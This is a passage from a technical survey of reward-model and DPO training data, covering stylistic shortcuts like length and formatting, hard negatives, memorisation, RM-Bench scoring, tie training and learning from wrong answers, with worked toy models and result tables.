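| Model in training | One larger and one smaller model (average of five pairs) | Nine models, no judge | Original data: many models and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
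| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The policies ranked a much larger share of training pairs correctly in the two-model data than in the original data, a difference of about 27%, but training on the two-model data helped less on the benchmarks. A shortcut would produce this result. However, a wide gap in quality between the two models would also make pairs easy to rank, and the experiment did not hold response quality fixed.

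Curci and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the causal link only indirectly. A direct test would change only the stylistic features and retrain. They judged this impractical on a large mixed dataset, where the relevant features vary by type of prompt. Instead, they reasoned that if the models' habits are the cause, using more models should help even without a judge. For the middle column of the table, they sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores, and for each prompt took the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. Three of the four trained models improved on the two-model average, though all four stayed well below the results from the original data.

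That is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because changing the models also changes the content of the responses. The individual results don't closely follow length bias either. The Gemma 2 pair had the largest length bias, but the four models in the table gained about 0.5 points on average from its data and almost nothing from the Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B data. The training loss was divided by length, which may have weakened the length shortcut.

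### How little biased data it takes

An earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, first released in 2024, did change style alone, but in reward models. They started with a filtered version of UltraFeedback with no examples containing bold text or lists, and added a few pairs in which the chosen response had bold text or a list and the rejected response was the same text without it. They then trained a reward model built on Llama 3 8B and measured how often it preferred the formatted version of otherwise identical responses.

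Without the extra pairs, the reward model preferred lists 51% of the time, close to chance. Adding roughly 100 pairs, or 0.14% of the dataset, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. When the biased reward models then labelled pairs for DPO, the trained policy used bold text and lists more often than before.

So few pairs may have been enough because each one isolated the feature completely, and nothing in the rest of the data contradicted it. These were very hard pairs by edit distance, closer together than the Canberra and Sydney sentences. When two responses are nearly identical, the reward model learns from whatever difference remains, which here was only formatting. The reward model slightly favored bold text, at 57.5%, after seeing none in its preference data, so removing a feature from the data does not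 guarantee that the model will be indifferent to it.

### Surface patterns in existing preference data

Researchers who look only for lists and bold text will miss stylistic patterns they didn't think of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests then check whether each pattern correlates with a label, first on one part of the data and then on a held-out part.

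They applied these steps to RewardBench 2, a set of preference pairs for testing reward models, and measured each association as an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of a given label are twice as high when the pattern is present. Some of their results, by subset, were:

| Subset | Pattern in the response | Label it predicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Chosen | 25.5 |
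| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.8 |

In the Focus subset, length and bullet points predict the rejected response, the reverse of the usual bias. A reward model that scores long answers higher would do badly there, and one that scores them lower would look better than it is. Some of the patterns are not strictly shortcuts. Declining may be the right answer to a request for someone's private information, and refusals often include an apology. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the tests.

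A model doesn't necessarily use an association in the data. A further step in UNMASK edits a pattern out of a text and checks whether a model's prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava ran this step on two classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, but not on reward models. One pattern, with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of about 10, yet they found no sign that either classifier relied on it.

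### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked at the models instead of the data. They trained the same small reward model, built on Llama 3.2 1B, on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and absent 5 times. For each pair they computed

memorisation = average P(chosen wins) when the pair was in training − average P(chosen wins) when it was not.

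If the average probability is 0.9 with the pair in training and 0.3 without it, the memorisation score is 0.6. The general rules that the reward model learned from other data favour the wrong response in this pair, so the model gets the pair right only when it has trained on it. If both averages are high and the score is near zero, the general rules were enough to get the pair right.

PRISM, one of two human preference datasets used in the study, takes the opening responses of its conversations from 21 language models. Which model wrote a response was the strongest predictor of how the reward models performed on unseen pairs. The reward models had in effect learned which language models people tend to like, and used the writing to tell them apart. This is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known, since the popular models often do write the better answer. But when a less popular model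 had written the preferred response, accuracy on unseen pairs fell sharply, and the reward models had to memorise those cases.

In the second dataset, which Verhoeven and colleagues call Community, all the responses at each turn come from one language model, so this clue is missing. There, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics and treat the result as an artefact of how the data was collected. Another possible explanation is that these users wanted different things from a chatbot.

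Length and complexity acted as a shortcut in both datasets. The reward models handled unseen pairs well when the chosen response was longer or more complex, but had to memorise pairs in which it was not. Many of the most strongly memorised PRISM pairs had very brief chosen responses, some of a single word.

Much of the reward models' memorisation was also of easy pairs. The more strongly a user had favoured the chosen response, the better the reward models did on that pair after training on it, while on unseen pairs in PRISM the strength of the preference made little difference. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that an ideal reward model would instead use general rules for clear cases and memorise subtle ones. In PRISM, though, the training loss used the strength of the preference, which could explain part of the effect on trained pairs. The researchers also note that all of these results are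 associations, since they did not edit the responses or the models' internals to see whether the predictions changed. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated a reduced version of the study with a larger model from the same family.

### Testing for reliance on style

A style-only classifier, such as the one Curci and colleagues trained on formatting features, measures how well style predicts which response was preferred in a dataset. It doesn't measure how a reward model uses that information, and it covers only the features chosen as its inputs.

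For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write both responses to each question, one following the criteria that matter to a particular user and the other avoiding them. They then trained two classifiers on style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other used five measures, including length and punctuation. Neither exceeded 65% accuracy, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the benchmark has no stylistic shortcut that a reward model could exploit.

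By the accuracy formula, however, a single feature would give 65% accuracy if it appeared 30 percentage points more often on one side. The six reward models in the same analysis averaged between about 60% and 68%, so style alone did nearly as well as some of them. The comparison favors the classifiers, because they had trained on pairs from the benchmark. Accuracy stayed above 50% here even though one model generated both responses, probably because two sets of instructions can make the same model write in two different styles.

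Paraphrasing the responses tests the reward model directly. Ma and colleagues had another language model reword every response while keeping its meaning, then scored the new versions with the six reward models. If a reward model had depended on particular phrases, its accuracy should have dropped. The largest change was 2.1 percentage points, within the margin of error. This is better evidence than the classifiers provide, but a reworded answer can keep its length and layout. If the chosen response was longer before the rewording, it may well still be longer afterwards, and the test would then miss a preference for length.

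A stricter test changes only one response in each pair. *SteerRM* (2026), which presents a method for editing reward models, reports that adding minor politeness markers to the rejected responses lowered the accuracy of the Skywork reward model from 65.5% to 61.0%. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 in the same way, using pairs with and without formatting, and their pairs show that a bias can be uneven. ArmoRM, the reward model that Huang and Goyal used, preferred the version with bold text 98% of the time but was almost indifferent to lists, at 50.5%. Another reward model, trained further to remove several known biases, had a weaker preference for bold text than the model it came from, but its preference for lists had grown from 68.5% to 84%. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a benchmark of transformed inputs.

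### RM-Bench and its three scores

*RM-Bench* (Liu et al., 2025) points out that early benchmarks often tested whether reward models could tell a stronger model's responses from a weaker model's. Such a benchmark has the same flaw as training data from two models, because a reward model can score well by recognising each model's style. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the preferred answer in the maths part of RewardBench often puts its final result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected one puts it after "# Answer".

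RM-Bench controls style instead. It has about 1,330 prompts, by the count in *AdaJudge* (2026), covering chat, code, maths and safety. Since the correct and the incorrect response to each prompt both exist in the three styles described earlier, there are nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Incorrect, short | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
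| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Each score is the average accuracy over its three comparisons. In the Normal comparisons, the two responses have the same style but differ in content. The Canberra and Sydney sentences would count as Normal. A one-word answer of "Canberra" paired with a neatly formatted page praising Sydney as the capital would count as Hard.

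A simple model relates the three scores. Let c be the advantage that a reward model gives the correct response for its content, and s the bonus it gives for more elaborate style. The correct response's advantage is c + s on Easy pairs, c on Normal pairs and c − s on Hard pairs. Suppose c varies from pair to pair along a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and s is 0.7. The reward model would rank 88% of Easy pairs correctly, 69% of Normal pairs and 42% of Hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* reports similar figures of 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4% for a real reward model built on Gemma 2 9B.

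A reward model that guessed at random would score about 50% on every split, so one that scores below 50% on Hard pairs prefers the wrong response more often than the right one. Lack of subject knowledge would not explain this in a model that gets 70% of Normal pairs right, since the Hard pairs use the same correct and incorrect answers in different styles. In the example, the reward model would get 31% of the pairs wrong on content alone, and the style bonus reverses a correct judgement in another 27%. A model can also score above 50% on Hard pairs and still rely heavily on style. One that scores 90% on Normal pairs and 60% on Hard pairs does, and it stays above chance only because it judges content more accurately.

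The Hard score can mislead when read alone. If the style bonus in the example shrinks to zero, all three scores become 69%. The Hard score rises by 27 points and the Easy score falls by 19, but the model judges content exactly as well as before. The Easy score falls because the bonus had inflated it. If training overshoots and s becomes −0.7, the Hard score climbs to 88% and the Easy score drops to 42%. This would look like a great success from the Hard score alone, but the model now penalises detail and formatting as strongly as it used to reward them. Falling Easy scores are common in practice. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that the existing methods it tested consistently lowered Easy scores while raising Hard ones. A sharp fall in the Normal score would be more worrying, because it would suggest that the model had become worse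 at judging content.

*RM-Bench* (Liu et al.) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even state-of-the-art ones averaged only 46.6% when style favored the worse response. DPO-trained models, which can serve as reward models through their implicit reward, did better than ordinary reward models. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured five reward models before applying its correction. Their Hard scores ranged from 44.6% to 60.0%, with two below 50%. The paper also includes a test, built from Chatbot Arena data, in which style conflicts with what people preferred. Four of the five models scored between 20% and 36% on this test, and the fifth scored 50.7%.

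RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown formatting, so a reward model could have equal Easy, Normal and Hard scores and still favour a confident tone or answers that agree with the user.

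## The argument that hard negatives weaken shortcuts

The case for training on the Sydney sentence instead of the sloppy reply about beaches rests on five premises:

1. When the negative is easy, style separates it from the chosen response.
2. Training favours the feature that is easiest to use.
3. A hard negative shares the chosen response's style.
4. Only content can then lower the loss.
5. The model can represent that content.

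The conclusion is that training on hard negatives makes a model rely less on style. Each premise holds for only some pairs. Even where all five hold, the conclusion depends on how much the model relied on style to begin with.

### Easy negatives and easy features

Style often separates an easy negative from the chosen response, especially when different models write the two. But a negative can be easy because of its content. "The capital of Peru is Lima, a coastal city on the Pacific" is an easy negative for the question about Australia, and it has the same style as the Canberra sentence. A model can't rank that pair by style, although it only has to detect which country each answer is about. Replacing easy negatives with hard ones therefore removes a stylistic shortcut only if the easy ones differed in style from the chosen responses.

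A very small reward model shows what "easiest to use" means in the second premise. Let the score be

r = a · content + b · style,

where content is 1 for the right city and 0 for a wrong one, and style counts formatting devices such as headings and lists. Training sets the weights a and b. A pair can then be written as the chosen response's values minus the rejected one's. In the pair (1, 2), the chosen response is right, the rejected one is wrong, and the chosen one has two more formatting devices. With the Bradley-Terry loss, each training step changes (a, b) in proportion to

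(1 − P) · (content difference, style difference),

where P is the probability that the model currently gives to the chosen response.

If both weights start at zero, training on pairs of the form (1, 2) raises the style weight b twice as fast as the content weight a, so b equals 2a throughout training. If a correct but plain answer is then compared with a wrong answer that has two formatting devices, the difference is (1, −2). The correct answer's advantage is a − 2b = −3a, so the model scores the wrong answer higher.

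Learning style also weakens the training signal for content. When a reaches 1 and b reaches 2, the score gap on the training pairs is 5 and 1 − P has fallen to 0.007, so the content weight has almost stopped growing. In a model trained on pairs that differ only in content, 1 − P is still 0.27 when a reaches 1.

The second premise is therefore roughly right, although training also gives some weight to content, not only to the easiest feature. Content just gets less weight than it would without competition. In a real network, how easy a feature is to learn depends both on how much the responses differ in it and on how clearly the network represents it before training starts.

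### What a shared style leaves to learn

The third premise wrongly equates difficulty with similarity. Of the five measures of hardness, only edit distance limits how much the responses can differ in style, and even a few edits can add bold text.

If the two styles are the same, the style term cancels out of the loss. A step on a pair of the form (1, 0) changes a but not b, so the fourth premise holds exactly in the small model. In a language model, "only content" means whatever still differs between the two answers, including the word "Sydney" itself and any odd phrasing left over from rewriting an answer. A model can also lower the loss by memorising individual pairs, as Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models did when their general rules ranked a pair wrongly.

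Memorising becomes more likely when the fifth premise fails. A model with no information about Australia's capital has no content feature that ranks the Canberra sentence above the Sydney one. Partial knowledge causes a different problem when the dataset also contains pairs whose responses differ in style. If the model's content feature is a noisy measure of the truth, style can add information about the label, so training will give style some weight.

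### A style weight that is already there

Reward models start out with stylistic biases. Zhang and colleagues trained one on preference data without any bold text, and it still slightly preferred bold text. So suppose the small model starts with a = 0 and b = 1.

Training it on style-matched pairs, (1, 0), raises a and leaves b at 1. When the correct but plain answer is compared with the wrong answer with two formatting devices, its advantage is a − 2, so it ranks lower until a exceeds 2. If every label is right, a eventually passes 2, though it grows more and more slowly. If labellers get 20% of the pairs wrong, a settles at 1.39, where σ(a) = 0.8, and the plain answer never ranks higher. Training on matched pairs alone can fix this ranking only if more than 88% of the labels are right.

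Style-reversed pairs, in which the better answer has less style, lower the style weight b. Each step on (1, −1) raises a and lowers b by the same amount, so the plain answer scores higher once a passes 2/3 and b drops below 1/3. But with more training, b can fall below zero. If a reaches 2 and b reaches −1, the model will rank a right answer with three formatting devices below a plain wrong one.

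A tied pair has two equally good responses that differ in style, such as (0, 2), and the formatted one is labelled as chosen half the time. When the style weight b is 1, the model gives the formatted response a probability of 0.88. Before multiplying by the step size, a label that favors the formatted response raises b by 2 × 0.12 = 0.24, and a label that favors the other response lowers b by 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, so b falls by 0.76 on average. At b = 0 the two changes cancel, and when b is negative the average change is upward, so ties move the style weight toward zero and keep it there.

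| Pair | Difference (content, style) | Content weight | Style weight, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy negative with less style | (1, 2) | Rises | Rises twice as fast |
| Style-matched | (1, 0) | Rises | Stays at 1 |
| Style-reversed | (1, −1) | Rises | Falls, and can go below zero |
| Tied, labelled half and half | (0, 2) | No change | Falls to zero |
| Tied, formatted response always chosen | (0, 2) | No change | Rises |

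The pairs in the last row are false negatives. Zhang and colleagues biased their reward model with a few pairs of this kind. Training on the same two responses can create a style preference or remove one, depending on how they are labelled.

So far the small model has trained on one kind of pair at a time. Mixing them gives a better case for hard negatives. Suppose half the dataset is (1, 2) pairs and half is matched (1, 0) pairs, with 80% of the labels right in each half. The matched pairs bring a to 1.39. If the style weight b were still 1, the model would give the chosen response in the other pairs a probability of about 97%, but those labels are right only 80% of the time, so the other pairs pull b down. The loss is lowest at a = 1.39 and b = 0. The matched pairs don't affect b directly. They set the weight on content, and once the model has learned that weight, using style no longer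 lowers the loss on the other pairs.

This works only if the labels don't favour style. If labellers like formatting, so that 95% of the labels are right when the better answer is the formatted one, the loss is lowest at b = 0.78. The plain answer then narrowly loses again, by 0.17. Matched pairs can remove a shortcut that comes from confusing style with content, but not the labellers' own preference for style.

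### Contrastive learning and the Trifeature images

The main theoretical work on hard negatives and shortcuts is about images. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, studied contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to turn each image into a list of numbers without using labels. For an anchor image x, the positive x⁺ is an altered copy of the same image, and the negatives x⁻ are other images. The encoder f has to make the anchor more similar to the positive than to the negatives. With one negative, the standard loss, InfoNCE, is

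−log σ( [f(x)·f(x⁺) − f(x)·f(x⁻)] / τ ).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with similarity to the anchor in place of the score. The full version has many negatives in each comparison, and a small temperature τ gives more weight to those most similar to the anchor.

Their two propositions concern features that an encoder suppresses. An encoder suppresses a feature if its encodings have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. Both propositions assume that an image's features are independent and uniformly distributed, that encodings have length 1, and that there are unlimited negatives. The first proposition is that for any feature, one encoder that suppresses it and another that fully distinguishes its values both reach the lowest possible loss. Training to a low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that an encoder has learned any particular feature.

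The second proposition deals with hard negatives. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share certain features, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses those features and has to tell the images apart by the features they don't share. This supports the claim that a shared style forces a model to use content, but it also means the encoder loses the features the negatives share with the anchor.

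Robinson and colleagues tested this on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten possible values for each. They trained encoders from scratch and measured how well a linear classifier could predict each feature from the encodings. They made the task harder by lowering the temperature and by sampling negatives closer to the anchor. Encoders trained with easy negatives represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Hard negatives improved shape and texture but made colour worse. Across 33 encoders with different settings, those with a lower loss had fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture.

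The result confirms that the difficulty of the negatives affects which features a network learns. But it also shows a trade-off, whereas the argument for hard negatives would lead us to expect only a gain. The researchers avoided the trade-off with another technique that alters the encodings during training to make the features the network already uses less helpful. This improved all three features at once.

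### From image encoders to reward scores

Part of the second proposition also holds exactly for preference pairs. A feature that both responses share cannot lower the Bradley-Terry loss, just as a feature that all the images share cannot help an encoder tell them apart.

The claim that training suppresses the shared feature doesn't apply to reward models. InfoNCE is lowest when the encodings spread evenly over the sphere. If all the negatives share the anchor's colour, the encodings of red images and of blue images must each cover the whole sphere evenly to minimize the loss, so the two distributions become the same. A reward score, by contrast, can include any amount of credit for style, because that credit cancels on a style-matched pair. Training on matched pairs therefore leaves an existing style weight in place, as in the small model with b = 1, whereas a contrastive encoder would have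 lost the feature.

The hard negatives also differ in how they are selected. One of the two methods in the Trifeature experiment selects images that the current encoder places close together. These tend to share the features the encoder currently relies on, so the selection adapts as the encoder changes. Most preference datasets are fixed before training begins. Pairs that match in length and formatting may still differ in tone, and if a model starts to use tone as a shortcut, it will continue to train on the same pairs.

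The starting points also differ. Colour was the easy feature because it could be read fairly accurately even from an untrained encoder. A pretrained language model already represents many facts as well as many features of style, so style may have less of an initial advantage, particularly on questions the model can answer reliably. The Trifeature result makes it plausible that harder pairs change what a reward model learns, but it is not enough to predict by how much, or whether an existing preference for style will shrink.

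The trade-off suggests that a reward model won't learn to prefer relevant, polite answers from a dataset in which every pair matches in relevance, politeness and formatting. The model won't necessarily unlearn those preferences if it already has them, but this risk is a reason to keep some easy negatives.

### Tie training

A method called tie training uses ties to pull style weights to zero. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* for DPO policies in which each response's log-probability is a weighted sum of features plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The implicit reward is then linear, as in the small model above. They divide the features into causal ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones, which don't. They assume that changing only the spurious features would not change anyone's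 preference, and that the implicit reward gaps are small enough for a straight line to approximate σ.

Their first theorem gives the weights that training would reach with unlimited data. For one content feature and one style feature, the style weight is

b = (2/β) · (μₛ · S_cc − μ_c · S_cs) / (S_cc · S_ss − S_cs²).

Here μ_c and μₛ are the average content and style differences between chosen and rejected responses, S_cc and S_ss are the averages of the squared differences, and S_cs is the average of the product of the two differences. Style can get weight because chosen responses score higher on it on average (μₛ), or because it goes together with content (S_cs). The theorem is that b is nonzero whenever μₛ or S_cs is nonzero, unless the two terms in the numerator cancel.

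Three of the researchers presented the work on the Effective Altruism Forum on 6 July 2026. There, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, conclude that DPO and RLHF make models care about every feature that correlates with quality in training, even if no label is wrong. That is too strong, because the cancellation occurs in an important case. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and respond only to content, choosing one response over another with probability σ(k · content difference). For small differences, this gives

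μ_c = k · S_cc / 2 and μₛ = k · S_cs / 2,

so the numerator is zero. Without the straight-line approximation, the full loss is also lowest at b = 0. Style can correlate with content quite strongly and still get no weight, as it did in the mixed dataset with 80% correct labels. For style to keep some weight, something else has to be true: labellers respond to style, for instance, or the model sees content imperfectly, or the labels depend on content in a way that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe. Each of these is plausible for real data, but the correlation alone is not enough.

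The second main theorem covers the case where the role of style changes after training. It bounds the shortfall from the best possible policy by the sum of two terms, one for limited data and one for training on the wrong distribution. Collecting more pairs from the same distribution shrinks only the first term, so it won't correct a style weight that is wrong because of how the pairs were built.

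Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses with random labels to the ordinary data and leaves the loss unchanged. The central result is that this reduces the policy's reliance on spurious features. In the simplest case, where content and style are uncorrelated and all the spurious features vary equally, the new style weight is at most

α · λ₀ / (α · λ₀ + (1 − α) · σ²)

times the old one. Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ₀ and σ² are the average squared style differences in the ordinary and tied pairs. If ties make up a quarter of the data and σ² is five times λ₀, the style weight falls to 37.5% of its earlier value. If σ² equals λ₀, it falls only to 75%. Ties do more when their styles differ more.

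Ties always shrink the weight when there is a single style feature, but the proof for several features needs a further assumption, which Moya and colleagues call spurious driving term stability. Roughly, it requires that adding ties does not strengthen the ordinary data's combined pull toward spurious features. *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), shows that individual ties can increase reliance on spurious features, because the ordinary pairs keep pulling on the other weights while the tie acts on its own style difference. It also shows that a tie has no effect if the policy already gives both responses the same implicit reward. The paper therefore recommends choosing ties with a large implicit reward gap, which on average reduce reliance most.

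Ties have a further limit in DPO. The implicit reward is measured relative to the reference model, so the weights in these theorems are too. Ties therefore pull the policy back only to the reference model's style, which can undo a preference for lists that DPO added but not one that the reference model already had.

### Evidence and objections

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, which had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Spurious details, such as the size of the lobby and the number of employees, had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in training. The tests kept this correlation, removed it or reversed it:

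| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, small spurious differences | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, large spurious differences | 92% | 83% | 87% |

One objection is that the models trained with ties also saw more data. Thornley and colleagues reply that the kind of tie mattered even when the amount of data was the same. They also cite a separate experiment in which a small neural network's accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000, but rose to around 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data. These are good answers, but the last row of the table is still odd, because a model that still relies partly on spurious details should do better when the correlation is removed than when it is reversed. Either the test sets differ in difficulty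 or the change is more complicated than a smaller weight on those details.

The hotel details are also facts in the prompt, not features of the response's style. The experiment shows that ties can weaken a shortcut in a language model, but not that they weaken a preference for length or formatting. Thornley and colleagues list verbosity, sycophancy, larger models and real data as things still to test.

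Results from other tasks are less encouraging. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO data made models worse at translation and summarisation. They avoided this decline by changing DPO to allow ties as an outcome. They measured task performance, not reliance on style, so both findings could be true. Still, the absence of any harm in the hotel experiment may not carry over to real text.

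On the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the method "somewhat like cheating", since it removes the effect of a correlation by weakening that correlation in the dataset. The commenter asked how it would help when human judges can see only whether a response looks good. One of the researchers answered that if two responses are equally good and one looks better, training on them as a tie reduces the weight on looking good, but doesn't help find such pairs. Participants in another exchange reached a compromise in which careful judges could pick out responses that seem equally good after close inspection. Training on these ties would reduce a model's reliance on whatever fools a hurried judge, but not on whatever fools a careful one.

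This objection applies to all the pairs in the small model, because someone has to judge content separately from style to build any of them. To build a tie, labellers have to judge that two responses are equally good, and if they overrate formatted answers, they will match a good plain answer with a worse formatted one. If the difference between the two is (1, −2), training on that pair as a tie pulls the small model toward a = 2b, where two formatting devices offset the wrong city. Style then keeps a positive weight as long as content has a positive weight.

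Thornley and colleagues compare ties with style-reversed pairs, which they call aimed preferences. A developer can build a reversed pair only for a feature someone has named and can measure, whereas a varied set of ties also acts on features nobody has thought of, provided the tied responses differ in them. Each reversed pair lowers a spurious weight more than a tie does, but the difference is small when the weight is large, and reversed pairs can push the weight below zero. Unlike ties, they also teach content. Crome, a method for training reward models, uses a similar idea in its neutral pairs.

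### Which kind of pair a hard negative is

Suppose someone uses a reward model with a = 1 and b = 1 to find hard negatives. Some of the pairs with a small reward gap will have a plain right answer and a formatted wrong one, as in the Melbourne example, with differences like (1, −1). If a reliable label comes from another source, such a pair is style-reversed, and training on it will lower the style weight. If the same reward model also supplies the labels, it will label the wrong answer as chosen whenever the formatting slightly outweighs the mistake, and training on that label will raise the style weight.

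Selecting pairs with a high held-out loss has a similar effect, since it picks up both style-reversed pairs and mislabelled ones. Selecting pairs with a small edit distance comes closest to guaranteeing a style match, but it also picks up ties that differ only in a few formatting marks. Selecting responses that are close in a network's representation matches them on the features that dominate the representation, which may or may not include style. Selecting negatives with a high per-token likelihood does not constrain the chosen response, so the pair could belong in any row of the table.

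Training on hard negatives can therefore raise the style weight, lower it or leave it unchanged. The result depends on how the two responses differ in style, and on whether the labels favor the response with better content when style favors the other one.

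## Experiments with wrong answers the model finds likely

To keep a likely mistake close in style to the chosen response, researchers can take both from the policy itself.

### Sampling both responses from the policy

The procedure works for prompts whose answers someone can check, such as maths problems and factual questions:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the policy, for example 16.
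2. Compare each answer with the answer key.
3. Keep one wrong answer, for example the one that came up most often.
4. Pair it with a correct answer from the same 16.
5. Train the policy on these pairs, usually with DPO.

Suppose the policy is asked for Australia's capital 16 times and answers Canberra seven times, Sydney six times, Melbourne twice and Perth once. Sydney is the most common wrong answer, so one of those six responses becomes the negative. The share 6/16 estimates how often the policy gives that answer in any wording, whereas per-token likelihood applies to a single text. Long solutions are rarely identical, so developers can count their final answers instead.

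If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the prompt yields no pair. A policy that is right 5% of the time has a 56% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. The dataset therefore leaves out many of the questions the policy is worst at, unless correct answers come from another source.

When the same policy writes both the correct and incorrect answers, the accuracy formula for paired generators implies that guessing the label from style will be close to chance, unless the policy writes differently when it is wrong. For example, an answer that hits the length limit before reaching a conclusion counts as wrong, so length and a missing conclusion could predict the label.

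A shared source also makes DPO more likely to change what the policy produces. If the chosen response is unfamiliar, raising its probability from one in a billion to one in a million gives it a large implicit reward, but the policy will still almost never produce it.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used the most frequent wrong answer of 16 as the negative but took the chosen response from the dataset's answer key. Their models had to answer factual questions with a single name or phrase, without reasoning first. The researchers removed test questions about facts that also appeared in training. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, they compared DPO on these pairs with reinforcement learning, in which the model kept sampling new answers and received a reward for each correct one:

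| Model | Before training | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.15% | 30.48% | 46.39% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.79% | 23.06% | 36.91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.42% | 22.94% | 34.12% |

DPO barely changed accuracy, even on the training questions, so using a likely mistake as the rejected answer was not enough to improve recall. In the reinforcement learning runs, the policy generated the correct answers, and the wrong answers changed as the policy did. Either difference could explain the gap between the two methods. Fresh wrong answers do seem to help, because Llama reached only 36.70% when it trained repeatedly on just its own newly sampled correct answers. Yang and colleagues did not run DPO with random negatives for comparison, so their results do not show whether the likely ones helped.

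### A second head trained on wrong answers

In DPO, it is hard to tell how much a policy learned from the rejected responses and how much from the chosen ones. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated the two by fine-tuning a pair of "heads", each a small set of added weights on the same language model. The positive head trained on questions with correct answers and the negative head on questions with wrong answers. Both learned in the ordinary way, by raising the probability of the answers in their data. To answer a multiple-choice question, the combined model, called Likra (for likelihood ratio), gives each option the score

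score(q, a) = log p₊(a | q) − log p₋(a | q),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities from the positive and negative heads. It then picks the option with the highest score.

Suppose the positive head gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 and "Canberra" 0.35, so on its own it would pick Sydney. If the negative head gives them 0.60 and 0.15, the ratios of positive to negative probability are 0.67 for Sydney and 2.33 for Canberra, and Likra picks Canberra. The score has the same form as DPO's implicit reward, with the negative head in place of the reference model. A feature that changes an option's probability by the same factor under both heads, such as an unusual phrase, cancels out.

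Hamdan and Yuret tested this on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. They trained on 6,615 questions and tested on 1,172 others. For each training question, they picked the wrong answer at random from the question's options. They also used HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the right ending for a short description of an everyday activity.

| Model | Benchmark | No fine-tuning | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
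|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of Mistral-7B's gain on ARC came suddenly, when the number of wrong answers went from 64 to 128. Accuracy rose by nearly 15 percentage points in only eight more training steps. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Replacing the positive head with the original model, so that all the fine-tuning data consisted of wrong answers, gave a similar learning curve. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers cannot teach the model the science it needs for ARC, so it must already have had that knowledge,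 and training on them made it usable.

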